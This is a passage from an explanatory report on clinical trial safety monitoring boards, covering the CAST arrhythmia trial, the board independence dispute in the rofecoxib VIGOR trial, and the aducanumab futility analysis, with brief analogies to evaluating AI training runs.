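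The board met on 16 and 17 April. The checks had confirmed the earlier figures, and the results for the three drugs combined had crossed the boundary for harm. Nearly all the deaths had occurred among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos, so the board considered those patients separately. *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators' first publication of the results, reports 33 deaths from arrhythmia or cardiac arrests among 730 patients on the two drugs and 9 among 725 on placebo, after an average of ten months. Counting all causes, 56 patients on the drugs (7.7%) and 22 on placebo (3.0%) died. The board recommended stopping both drugs but continuing with moricizine, which had few deaths and a slight trend in its favour.

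| Results | Active drug | Placebo | Approximate z-score for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as the board saw them (three drugs) | 19 | 3 | 3.4 |
| September 1988, with late reports added (three drugs) | 22 | 10 | 2.1 |
| April 1989 (encainide and flecainide) | 33 | 9 | 3.7 |
| Final count, 1991 (encainide and flecainide) | 43 | 16 | 3.5 |

The table counts sudden or arrhythmic deaths and, at least in the last two rows, cardiac arrests that patients survived. The z-scores use the same simple calculation as the heart attack example. In the final count of 1,498 patients, 63 of the 755 on active drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest from any cause, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Doctors had resuscitated eight of these 89 people, seven of them on the drugs.

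The board told NHLBI of its recommendation the same day, and the investigators heard the next day. The public announcement followed within about ten days, well before any scientific paper. Many doctors were angry that they had learned of it from newspapers at the same time as their frightened patients. Maloney also gives the agencies' argument that alerting doctors first would have taken several months, during which more patients might have died.

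### What the delay cost

The board first saw the imbalance nearly six months before the call in which it learned which group had more events. During that time, investigators kept enrolling patients and giving them the drugs, and doctors outside the trial kept prescribing the drugs to a far larger group. Even with late reports added to the September figures, at least 11 more patients on active drugs had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest by the April meeting. Some of them would have died on placebo too, so the number of lives lost to the delay is uncertain.

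On the other hand, stopping in September would have meant acting on figures that were about to change. DeMets and Friedman report that, in retrospect, the split of 19 deaths to 3 would have crossed the boundary for harm. But clinics had not yet reported ten more deaths, seven of them in the placebo group, and the corrected split of 22 to 10 would not have crossed it. The board would have had to defend its decision to doctors who already believed in the drugs, soon after the evidence for it had weakened.

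Blinding probably explains only part of the delay. A board that knew 19 of the 22 deaths were among patients taking the drugs might still have thought the total too small to act on. But it would have had a strong reason to order the search for missing deaths immediately, and little reason to wait six months for the next meeting.

DeMets and Friedman put more weight on preparation. They want the committee in place before the trial starts and reports of deaths to reach it without months of delay. Sponsors often convene a board months after enrolment has begun, but in CAST the harm was clear by the time 15% of the expected deaths had occurred.

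### Should the committee itself be blinded?

CAST's board argued for coded reports on the grounds that members who do not know which group received the drug cannot let their hopes for it influence how they read the results. A coded report also reveals less if someone loses it.

Meinert (1998), in *Masked Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, argued that this objectivity comes at the expense of competence, which matters more when patients are at risk. Coding the groups makes sense only if a committee would respond to a difference in the same way whichever group it favoured, but committees usually need more evidence to stop for benefit than for harm. Members also look for other explanations before acting on a difference, and the useful questions depend on which group is doing better, so a blinded committee has to request two sets of analyses.

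Meinert also doubted that the right to unblind solves the problem, because members hesitate to use it. Asking to unblind looks like the first step towards stopping the trial, and the argument over whether to ask can take up several meetings. CAST fits this description fairly well. Its board had given itself the right to unblind at any time but did not use it when it saw a split of 19 to 3, and it learned which group was which only after staff elsewhere had warned of a problem.

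Regulators have largely accepted the case against blinding the committee. FDA recommends that committees know the actual treatments. It also describes a common compromise in which the printed report uses codes, in case someone mislays it, and members receive the key separately. CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees* likewise says that a committee's purpose is to review unmasked results by treatment group.

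A narrower dispute continues over whether people reviewing a safety problem should also see how well the treatment works. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, the device makers' association AdvaMed objected to wording in FDA's 2024 draft that would withhold effectiveness results from a committee or safety team in some of these reviews. Elsewhere in the draft, FDA says a committee needs both safety and effectiveness results to weigh benefit against risk.

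### How much evidence of harm is enough?

A symmetric boundary requires equally strong evidence to stop a trial for benefit or for harm, while an asymmetric one usually lets a committee stop for harm on weaker evidence. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) argues that planners should use asymmetric boundaries more often, especially when comparing a new treatment with an established one.

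Their main reason is that patients join a trial to find out whether a treatment helps. Once the results have ruled out a worthwhile benefit, patients gain little from proof that a new drug is harmful rather than merely useless. In a trial of enalapril given immediately after a heart attack, 11.0% of the treated patients and 10.2% of the placebo group had died by six months, a difference that chance could easily explain. The committee stopped the trial anyway, because a benefit was no longer plausible and doctors did not routinely give the drug so soon after a heart attack.

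A trial of the beta-blocker metoprolol in heart failure was designed to stop on weaker evidence for harm than for benefit. Stopping early for benefit required a z-score of 3.5, but the boundary for harm began at 2.6 and fell to 2.3. Doctors had feared that beta-blockers would be dangerous for these patients, so the planners wanted an early warning. The results crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through the trial.

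One reason to demand stronger evidence of harm before stopping a trial is that early trends can reverse. Early in ISIS-1, a trial of the beta-blocker atenolol, deaths were higher in the treated group by two standard errors, roughly the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The committee let the trial continue, and after 16,000 patients the drug had reduced deaths by 15%. In a trial of hormone therapy for women with heart disease, the treated group had 1.8 times the control group's risk of coronary heart disease after one year, but by four years the risks were almost equal. Stopping either trial at its worst point would have led to the wrong conclusion, and a drug with a damaged reputation may never be tested again.

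If doctors already use a drug widely, stopping its trial on weak evidence of harm protects the participants but may not persuade other doctors to stop prescribing it. DeMets and colleagues therefore recommend requiring stronger proof of harm for an established drug than for a new one. The FDA adds that a committee may need a precise measure of a harm if the treatment also seems to be working, since patients might reasonably accept some risk in exchange for the benefit.

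More patients can die while a committee waits for proof of harm. An early trial suggested that the heart failure drug vesnarinone cut deaths by more than half, and patients and cardiologists were enthusiastic. In the larger trial that followed, the committee let the trial continue after a benefit had become extremely unlikely, because stopping then would not have settled whether the drug was harmful. By the end, 292 patients on the higher dose had died, compared with 242 in a placebo group of almost the same size.

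Symmetric boundaries have been common. In *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman found them in most of the nine trials they collected. A symmetric boundary was reasonable for encainide and flecainide because they were approved, popular drugs, and the board had to convince the doctors who prescribed them.

The boundary's shape early in the trial mattered at least as much as its symmetry. At 5% of the expected deaths, an O'Brien-Fleming spending function would have required a z-score of about 10, but 22 deaths could produce at most 4.7, even if all of them were in the drug group. In April 1989, with 42 of the 300 expected deaths, it would have required nearly 6, and the actual z-score was 3.7. The O'Brien-Fleming rule, which is designed to prevent premature claims of benefit, would therefore have given the board no signal of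 harm at either meeting. CAST's boundary must have been much easier to cross early on.

### What only the comparison could show

No doctor treating patients in CAST could have discovered that the drugs were killing them. At the rates the trial found, a hospital with 50 patients in the trial, half of them on encainide or flecainide, would have seen about two deaths among the treated patients and one among the others in ten months. Three deaths among 50 heart attack survivors would not have surprised anyone, and the doctors did not know which patients were taking the drugs. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so the doctors had no warning from those either.

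Even the figures for the whole trial would have looked normal without a breakdown by treatment group. The planners had assumed that 11% of patients would die suddenly over three years, or about 3% in ten months at a steady rate. When the board stopped the two drugs, 42 of 1,455 patients, or 2.9%, had died of arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest. An investigator who saw every death report but didn't know which treatment each patient had received would have concluded that the trial was going as planned. For interim access to be useful, monitors therefore need to compare the groups, which is harder to arrange for a training run with no control group.

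CAST's own design had a similar gap. During the opening phase, when investigators were looking for a drug that worked, every patient took an active drug. More of them seemed to die than expected, but without a placebo group nobody could tell whether the drugs were responsible. When the trial continued with moricizine alone, the board had the investigators randomise patients during this two-week phase as well.

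In April 1991 the board, again reading coded tables, saw 12 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other during those two weeks. This time it asked which group was which, and learned that the 12 were on moricizine. The result had not crossed the boundary, which was now asymmetric, and the board voted to continue for three months. By July the count was 15 to 3 and the chance that the main study would show a benefit had fallen below 10%, so the board recommended stopping the trial. After the last reports arrived, the count for the two-week phase was 17 deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo.

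## The rofecoxib trial of 2000: how independent its safety board was

The safety board of the VIGOR trial advised Merck, which made and sold the painkiller being tested, rofecoxib (Vioxx). The boards of the propranolol and arrhythmia trials had advised a government institute that did not sell the drugs. The VIGOR board saw more heart problems among patients taking rofecoxib and let the trial continue. Reporters later found that its chair had owned Merck stock and that a Merck employee had attended its private deliberations.

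### A trial designed around the stomach

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as naproxen, can cause ulcers and bleeding because they block COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining, as well as COX-2, a related enzyme that is active in inflamed joints. Rofecoxib blocks only COX-2. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck ran the VIGOR trial to persuade the agency to remove the label's warning about stomach damage.

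Qian Li's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, written for the FDA, describes the trial's design. Between January 1999 and March 2000, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. All the patients needed a painkiller, and the trial had no placebo group.

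Merck planned one interim analysis, halfway to a target of 120 confirmed ulcers, perforations and bleeds, with an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary at a z-score of 2.75. By then there had been 20 of these events on rofecoxib and 46 on naproxen. A simple calculation gives a z-score of about 3.2, which crossed the boundary for benefit. The trial went on, probably because the plan also required at least 40 of the more serious stomach events, and there would have been fewer than 20.

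Li describes no threshold, agreed in advance, at which the board should consider stopping the trial because of heart attacks or strokes. A committee of specialists checked reports of these events, and the protocol listed other harms for analysis.

### The heart events

*Most Recent Vioxx Study Shows Merck Will Need More Than Courtroom Theatrics* (2005), a timeline on a website for people suing Merck, quotes the board's discussion on 18 November 1999 of "excess deaths and cardiovascular adverse experiences" in the rofecoxib group. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a post on a medical blog, quotes a report by the US broadcaster NPR that the gap between the groups widened as the trial went on. At its last meeting, in December, the board decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial.

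Li's review gives the final counts. The z-scores below use the simple calculation, and a positive score means more events on rofecoxib.

| Patients with at least one event | Rofecoxib (4,047) | Naproxen (4,029) | Approximate z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ulcer, perforation or bleed | 56 | 121 | −4.89 |
| Confirmed serious event caused by a blood clot | 45 | 19 | 3.25 |
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 35 | 18 | 2.34 |
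| Death from any cause | 22 | 15 | 1.15 |
| Any serious adverse event | 378 | 315 | 2.39 |

Rofecoxib clearly protected the stomach, but it was not safer than naproxen overall at this dose, because 63 more patients had a serious adverse event on rofecoxib. The largest relative difference was in heart attacks, with 20 on rofecoxib and about four on naproxen.

Three specialists NPR interviewed, Eric Topol, Paul Armstrong and Curt Furberg, thought in retrospect that the board should have stopped the trial. The board replied in writing that it could not tell whether rofecoxib was causing heart problems, naproxen was preventing them, or both.

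### Did naproxen protect the heart?

The board had biological reasons to be uncertain. COX-1 also helps the body make thromboxane, which promotes clotting. Aspirin protects the heart by blocking this process, and naproxen might do the same, whereas rofecoxib would not. On this explanation, rofecoxib was harmless to the heart and naproxen protected it. The other explanation was that rofecoxib made clots more likely. COX-2 helps blood vessels make prostacyclin, which prevents clots, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 would reduce prostacyclin and leave thromboxane untouched. Under either explanation, patients on rofecoxib would have more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, and a trial without a placebo group could not show which was correct.

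Merck preferred the first. It pointed out that in its studies of people with osteoarthritis or early Alzheimer's disease, patients on rofecoxib had no more serious clotting events than patients on placebo or other painkillers. An Australian trial judge examined this reasoning in a case brought by a man who had a heart attack while taking rofecoxib. According to the Federal Court's appeal judgment, *Merck Sharp & Dohme (Australia) Pty Ltd v Peterson* (2011), the judge found that Merck had reached its view by genuine analysis, but he was not satisfied that naproxen's protective effect was large enough to explain the heart attacks in VIGOR.

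The size of the difference supports his doubt. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, a fivefold difference would mean that naproxen prevented four of every five heart attacks. Because there were few heart attacks, the true ratio could plausibly have been as low as 1.72, but even then naproxen would have had to prevent about 42% of heart attacks. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events in the Randomized, Controlled Alzheimer's Disease Anti-Inflammatory Prevention*, the report of a later trial called ADAPT, cites 11 observational studies that together estimated a 14% lower risk with naproxen, though some of them found no significant protection. Janet Woodcock of the FDA later told PBS that there had been "very little evidence" for the naproxen explanation.

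The board did not have all of this evidence in December 1999, and it could reasonably have thought that naproxen explained part of the gap by protecting against heart attacks. But for patients and doctors choosing between the two drugs, rofecoxib carried the higher risk of a heart attack either way.

### Who decided how to count the heart attacks

Although the board let the trial continue, it asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible. According to NPR's report, Merck said it wanted to wait. When the board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, Merck proposed to analyse the events reported by a cut-off date one month before the trial ended, and he agreed. The cut-off for stomach events was later, so the trial counted the drug's benefit for longer than its harm.

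Three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib happened after the earlier date, and Merck and the investigators left them out of their November 2000 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal's editors published an "expression of concern" about the omission in December 2005 and reaffirmed it in March 2006.

One of the investigators, Thomas Schnitzer, gave a different account in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said the board itself had chosen the date, that it was about two weeks from the other cut-off, and that changing such rules afterwards would break a cardinal rule of research. The three extra heart attacks raised the estimated risk from four times that of naproxen to five times, which he considered essentially the same. They had also been public since February 2001. Merck also said that the heart attacks came after a predetermined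 date and that the article was fair and accurate, according to a news report reposted by the law firm Beasley Allen.

Schnitzer is right that three heart attacks barely change the statistical case. But "predetermined" is a generous word for the cutoff date. If NPR's account is correct, Merck and the board's chair set that date after the board had seen the heart results for each group. An analysis plan protects against selective counting only if the people who write it don't yet know which treatment the results favor.

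Deborah Shapiro, a senior biostatistician at Merck, testified in June 2005 that only she and the board knew the treatment groups during the trial. Her testimony is excerpted in Kline & Specter's *Deposition Testimony of Deborah Shapiro*, on the site of a law firm that sued Merck. NPR found that a Merck employee had attended all the board's meetings, including its private deliberations, and had written the minutes. This was presumably Shapiro. A lawyer for Merck said that the employee's presence did not stifle discussion.

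The deposition also covers the list of events that Merck sent to its outside specialists for checking. In December 1999, the month of the board's last meeting, the company removed some conditions, including congestive heart failure, from the list for all its trials of this type of drug. Shapiro testified that the staff who did this had not seen VIGOR's results by group, and that the deleted conditions were not producing suitable cases. The reason given in the document itself is that such conditions may follow a clot but are not clots. That is medically sensible, and Li's review still reports heart failure separately, with 19 cases on rofecoxib and 9 on naproxen. But when a sponsor revises its definitions near the end of a trial, outsiders have to trust that nobody involved knew the results.

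### The members' ties to Merck

Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair in 1999, according to NPR's report. Soon after he agreed to the cut-off date, he signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. By then the safety board had held its last formal meeting, but some patients were still taking the drugs. Furberg said the contract could look like a reward for loyalty.

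Weinblatt replied that he had used his independent medical judgement throughout and had followed the disclosure rules to the best of his ability. He said he resented the suggestion of a conflict because the safety board had finished its work before he joined the advisory board.

David Bjorkman, another of the five members, first told NPR that he had not advised or spoken for Merck while on the board or in the following year. After NPR obtained Merck documents showing that he had consulted for the company in that period, he checked his records and found he had given talks for its speakers' bureau in the summer of 1999, which he said he had forgotten. He owned no Merck stock.

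Merck's spokesman denied wrongdoing in general terms, calling any suggestion that the company had acted improperly in developing and marketing Vioxx "simply false" (Heinley, 2006, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*). John Martin, a former federal judge, reviewed the company's conduct for 20 months and concluded that its management had acted with integrity. Merck's board of directors had commissioned the review, which cost about $21 million (Los Angeles Times, *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*). Some of Merck's critics also had an interest in the dispute. Krumholz, Hines and colleagues (2007) disclose in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* that they had taken part in the litigation at the plaintiffs' request.

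None of this proves that money changed the board's decision, though nobody can now rule it out. Members with no financial ties could also have continued the trial after seeing the same results, because it had no stopping boundary for heart events and there was a rival explanation.

### The placebo trial that ended the argument

In February 2000, as VIGOR was finishing, Merck began APPROVe, which tested whether rofecoxib could prevent new growths in the bowel. It compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so protection by naproxen could not explain any difference. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had events caused by clots. There were 21 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 9 in the placebo group.

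APPROVe's safety board recommended that Merck unblind and stop the trial. According to the Federal Court of Australia, Merck learned of the board's findings on 23 September 2004, accepted the recommendation and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September. Krumholz and colleagues report that the company later faced claims from nearly 30,000 people.

By the simple calculation, the difference in APPROVe has a z-score of 2.36, well below the 3.25 in VIGOR. Yet APPROVe settled the matter because its comparison was clearer. There is also a limit to how much VIGOR's board can be blamed. Stopping in December 1999 would have ended the trial about three months early, while the drug stayed on sale for more than four years after the results were known, and the US label did not describe the heart findings until April 2002.

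### What independence consists of

Financial ties attracted the most attention and are the easiest part of independence to write a rule about. But the statistician David DeMets said in NPR's *Q&A* (2006) that it is not always clear which ties count as conflicts. Speaking for a sponsor about its product, for example, might be one. He declined to judge VIGOR itself, saying he did not know enough about it.

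Merck's influence over the analysis seems a more serious weakness than board members' ownership of Merck stock. Even if no member had owned stock, a Merck statistician would still have been present at their meetings, and their request for an analysis would still have gone to Merck. The company's influence determined when anyone would examine the heart attacks and which ones would count. A board that controlled the analysis could have included every event up to each patient's last visit.

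An independent statistician is a separate safeguard. There is no evidence that Shapiro leaked the results during the trial, but she watched them develop and then ran many of the analyses for Merck after the unblinding in March 2000. With an outside statistician, she would not have had both roles, and the board's members could have spoken without an employee of the sponsor taking notes.

The board also needed control over what it could ask. VIGOR's planners wrote a precise stopping boundary for stomach complications, where Merck hoped to show a benefit, but the members had to improvise when cardiovascular problems appeared. An evaluator of an AI model would be in a similar position if the developer chose all the tests.

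Public sponsors can also override a board. In the ADAPT trial, which compared naproxen and another painkiller with a placebo, NIH officials looked at the heart results themselves and stopped the trial in 2004 without a scheduled review by its safety board. *ADAPT*, a commentary on the decision, calls it inappropriate. Patients on naproxen had had 23 cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and those on placebo had had 22. The difference in risk was not statistically significant. NIH had no commercial interest in the drugs, but its officials were worried by news about related painkillers.

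### A route around the sponsor

VIGOR's board took its worries to Merck, and the FDA received the results only after the trial. A dispute in March 2021 shows what can happen when a board can write to someone other than the company. AstraZeneca was testing its Covid-19 vaccine, with US government funding, in more than 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, had appointed that trial's safety board.

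On 22 March AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic illness, based on 141 cases up to 17 February. The board had seen more recent cases. That night it wrote to the company, NIAID and a second government agency, objecting that AstraZeneca had used outdated figures that might be misleading. According to the Washington Post, which obtained the letter, the board put the effectiveness between 69% and 74%. NIAID made the board's concern public within hours and urged the company to release current data.

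AstraZeneca replied that its figures came from an interim analysis planned in advance. On 25 March it published an updated efficacy estimate of 76%, based on 190 cases, and the trial's journal article later that year gave 74%. The correction was small. NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, called the episode an unforced error by the makers of what was probably a very good vaccine. Publicising the dispute risked putting people off the vaccine.

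The complaint about the vaccine trial resembles the one about rofecoxib, because in both cases the company reported results up to an earlier date when later, less favourable events were known. The vaccine board obtained new figures in three days, whereas the medical journal took five years to raise its concern about the missing heart attacks in the rofecoxib trial. The board relied on a public funder that had appointed it, received its letter and was willing to embarrass the company. It did not write to the FDA or publish anything itself. A board that writes only to the sponsor has no such route outside the company unless its charter provides one.

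## The aducanumab trials of 2019: a futility rule and its disputed result

The American company Biogen tested aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in two large trials with an independent committee, an outside team of statisticians and a written stopping rule. The rofecoxib board, by contrast, had no boundary for the heart attacks it saw, and its statistician worked for the sponsor. In March 2019 the aducanumab committee applied the rule as written, and Biogen stopped both trials. Seven months later the company announced that one of them had succeeded.

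### Futility and conditional power

A futility rule marks the point at which a trial is unlikely ever to produce convincing evidence of benefit, while a boundary for benefit marks the point at which it already has. Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues explain in *Decisions About Early Termination* that stopping for futility spares participants a pointless burden and saves money. Futility is sometimes obvious. Ellenberg and Shaw, in *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility*, describe a trial of anti-clotting drugs for people with Covid-19 in which only three of 558 participants had a clot or similar event, so few that no realistic number of extra patients could have shown a benefit.

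Most cases are less clear, so committees often calculate conditional power, as the propranolol board did. Conditional power is the probability that the final result will be significant, and it depends partly on an assumption about the data still to come. Committees commonly consider stopping when it falls below a threshold of 10 to 20%. Such a rule cannot raise the false alarm rate, because it only gives a trial an extra chance to fail, but it does raise the chance of missing a treatment that works.

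The calculation splits the final z-score into two parts. If a fraction t of the data has arrived and the z-score so far is z, the existing data contribute z√t to the final score. The remaining data will contribute θ(1 − t) on average, where θ is the average z-score that a complete trial would produce if the assumed effect were real. Chance will move that second part up or down by a typical amount of √(1 − t). The conditional power is therefore:

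CP = Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

Suppose a trial is halfway through and has a z-score of 1.5. The existing data contribute 1.5 × √0.5, or about 1.06, to the final z-score. The rest of the projected score depends on what the statistician assumes about the second half.

| Assumed effect in the second half | Expected final z-score | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 10% |
| Same as in the first half | 2.12 | 59% |
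| What the planners hoped for (90% power) | 2.68 | 85% |

Given the same data and a 20% threshold, the committee would stop the trial under the first assumption and continue it under the other two.

### EMERGE and ENGAGE

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believe amyloid drives the disease, but 26 earlier drugs aimed at it failed in trials between 2002 and 2014, according to biostatistician Scott Emerson's *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (2022). Biogen began two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in 2015, because regulators usually want a drug to succeed in two trials. EMERGE treated 1,638 people with early Alzheimer's disease and ENGAGE treated 1,647. Each trial randomly assigned participants to infusions of a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks.

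The main outcome was the change in a score called the CDR-SB over 78 weeks. A clinician rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe), and adds up the ratings. The planners wanted a 90% chance of detecting a half-point difference between the high dose and placebo.

The futility analysis was due when about half the patients had had time to reach week 78. Statisticians would calculate four conditional powers, one for each dose in each trial, and both trials would count as futile if all four were below 20%. Each calculation would use the trial's own results for the data already collected and assume the average effect across both trials for the data still to come. A reasonable argument for pooling the trials in this way was that an estimate from twice as many patients is less affected by chance. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Superiority of combining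 two independent trials in interim futility analysis*, found that pooling led to better decisions even when the drug's effect differed somewhat between the trials.

The analysis covered patients who could have reached week 78 by 26 December 2018, who made up 49% of EMERGE and 57% of ENGAGE. *Futility Analysis and Conditional Power* (2022), a post on a biostatistics blog, gives the four results but swaps the trials' names. With the names corrected, the results were 11% for the low dose and 12% for the high dose in EMERGE, and 13% and 0% in ENGAGE. The committee recommended stopping. Biogen announced the end of both trials on 21 March 2019 and gave no further doses. Lopes reported in *Biogen and Eisai Halt Phase 3 Trials Testing Aducanumab for Early Alzheimer's* that the drug's developers said safety was not the reason.

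Many patients had not yet reached week 78 at the cut-off, and visits continued during the three months between the cut-off and the announcement. Biogen's final analysis used all data collected under blinded conditions up to 20 March, which gave it 65% more observations than the committee's statisticians had used.

| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline at the interim analysis | 18% less | 15% more |
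| Conditional power, trials pooled (the planned method) | 12% | 0% |
| Conditional power, each trial alone (calculated later) | 59% | 0% |
| Final difference in CDR-SB, in points | −0.39 | +0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| Final decline | 22% less | 2% more |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.83 |

*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that in EMERGE, scores worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose. The high dose also did significantly better than placebo on all three secondary measures of memory, thinking and daily life. In ENGAGE, the high dose did slightly better than placebo on two of these measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

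### Where the assumptions failed

The rule relied on the drug having similar effects in both trials. At the interim analysis the effects were in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out when pooled, so the forecast for the rest of EMERGE was based on almost no benefit. EMERGE resembled the halfway trial in the example, where the conditional power was 59% if the trend continued and 10% if the drug had no further effect. Deng and colleagues had defended pooling when the differences between trials were small to moderate, but this difference was large.

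The rule also assumed that later patients would respond like earlier ones, although Biogen had changed the dose partway through the trials. About two-thirds of the participants carried a gene variant, APOE4, that makes brain swelling more likely on this type of drug. The trials at first limited carriers in the high-dose group to 6 mg per kilogram of body weight, while other patients in the group received 10. In March 2017 Biogen raised the carriers' target to 10. The analysis plan counted carriers on either dose as "high dose" (quoted in Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and Barkhof, 2022, *Supplementary Information*).

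Among patients who enrolled before the change, 18% got the full course of 14 infusions at 10 mg/kg, compared with 49% of those who enrolled afterwards, according to Alzforum's *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure*. The interim analysis drew mostly on the earlier patients. ENGAGE had started a month before EMERGE and had enrolled about 200 more people by the time of the change, so more of its patients began on the lower dose.

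Emerson points out that Biogen's reasoning should have led it to revise the rule. If aducanumab did nothing, a higher dose would also do nothing, and the old forecast would still hold. But Biogen raised the dose because it expected a larger effect, and in that case the first half of the trial could not predict the second. Emerson would have dropped the futility analysis.

He also found two versions of the criterion, which careful readers could apply differently, so the rule was only partly fixed in advance. In one, the trials were futile unless at least one had a 20% chance of success. The other referred to a chance below 20% that both trials would succeed. Read literally, the second version would have made the high dose futile however well EMERGE was doing, because ENGAGE's chance of success was 0%.

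### A working drug or a lucky trial?

Some of the FDA's own reviewers believed that the futility rule had stopped trials of a drug that worked. The agency's clinical reviewer, Kevin Krudys, found EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive" because the benefit appeared on several measures that overlap only modestly (FDA, 2021). The agency's clinical pharmacologists ran simulations and concluded that EMERGE was very unlikely to be a false positive. They thought ENGAGE had probably missed a real effect by chance, mainly among patients who enrolled before the dose change. A few people whose disease progressed unusually fast were also in ENGAGE's high-dose group and worsened its average result.

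The agency's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, disagreed. He considered only the planned comparisons between randomised groups valid, and those gave one positive trial and one negative trial. In his view, explanations found afterwards could not cancel the negative result. He suggested that EMERGE's result might be partly due to faster decline in the placebo group after the dose change. He also saw no convincing link in individual patients between amyloid loss and slower decline.

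Emerson shares these doubts but does not attribute them to the early halt. The futility analysis gave Biogen no extra chance to declare success, so EMERGE's p-value keeps its usual meaning as the result of a single trial. The problem comes from selecting the better of two trials. If a drug is useless, the chance that at least one of two trials produces a p-value as low as 0.012 is about 2.4%, twice the chance for one trial. That is still fairly low, but the long series of failed amyloid drugs is a reason to ask for stronger evidence.

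The dosing explanation is plausible but seems too weak to account for the whole difference between the trials' results. *Evaluation of cognitive, functional, and behavioral effects observed in EMERGE*, a 2025 analysis, reports that the average cumulative dose in the high-dose groups was 109.1 mg/kg in ENGAGE and 118.3 mg/kg in EMERGE, a gap of about 8%. ENGAGE's high-dose patients also lost 16.5% less amyloid than EMERGE's. Gaps of that size seem unlikely to eliminate the benefit on the main outcome, especially since ENGAGE's low-dose group did slightly better than its high-dose group. The FDA memo itself describes lower exposure as a small contributing factor. EMERGE is evidence in the drug's favour, but only another trial could have shown whether its result would replicate.

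### Approval and withdrawal

Biogen took the new results to the FDA in June 2019, and the two agreed to analyse them together. The joint group first met that July, according to documents in the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). The FDA and Biogen then wrote a single briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The consumer group Public Citizen, which had followed hundreds of these advisers' meetings, could not recall another joint briefing document. Its *The FDA's inappropriate close collaboration with Biogen* (2020) argued that the staff who had worked with the company should not also judge its application.

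The advisers met on 6 November 2020. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020) reports that ten of them voted against treating EMERGE as primary evidence that the drug worked, none voted in favour and one was undecided. They also accused the FDA of presenting the analyses in a biased way. They returned repeatedly to Massie's review, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. Advisory Board (2021), a health-care research firm, reported that when senior FDA officials discussed the drug the following spring, only the head of the biostatistics office opposed approval. She thought the evidence was too weak for approval of any kind.

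The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 through its accelerated pathway, which allows approval based on a surrogate outcome that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The agency accepted the removal of amyloid, which both trials had clearly shown, as the surrogate. Doctors had once relied on the suppression of premature heartbeats as a similar surrogate. The FDA required a further trial to confirm the benefit, but Emerson notes that the results were not due for nine years.

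Several of the advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and halved it within months, after insurers refused to pay. The European Medicines Agency recommended against approval in December 2021, and in April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in randomised trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, saying it wanted to put its resources elsewhere. Whether aducanumab slows the disease is still unresolved.

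### What fixing the rule in advance achieved

Biogen argued for calculating conditional power separately for each trial, but only after it knew that the planned method had led to a finding of futility. If a committee could choose its formula after seeing the data, it could often find one that let a favoured trial continue. Fixing the rule beforehand prevented this, but the two trials still differed from each other, and the later patients still differed from the earlier ones.

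Biogen could have accounted for the dose change and kept that protection by revising the rule when it made the change, 21 months before the data cut-off. It had no unblinded results then, so no one could have suspected it of tailoring the rule to them. The difference between the trials was harder to foresee, but the plan could have said what to do if one appeared, for instance by allowing pooling only when the two results were reasonably close. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling in interim futility analysis for two parallel clinical trials* (Li, Roy and Deng, 2024) has since proposed a more flexible way to combine twin trials. Such planned checks would matter even more in a training run, where the model changes between looks by design.

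The futility rule was also not binding, though the committee seems not to have used this freedom. Emerson thinks a careful look at the separate results would have shown that EMERGE was the more promising trial. He estimates that a further 15 to 20% of the planned information was available by March, and he would have examined it before stopping. Ellenberg and Shaw suggest that committees look at conditional power under several assumptions, which in this case would have shown the committee both the 12% and the 59% figures.

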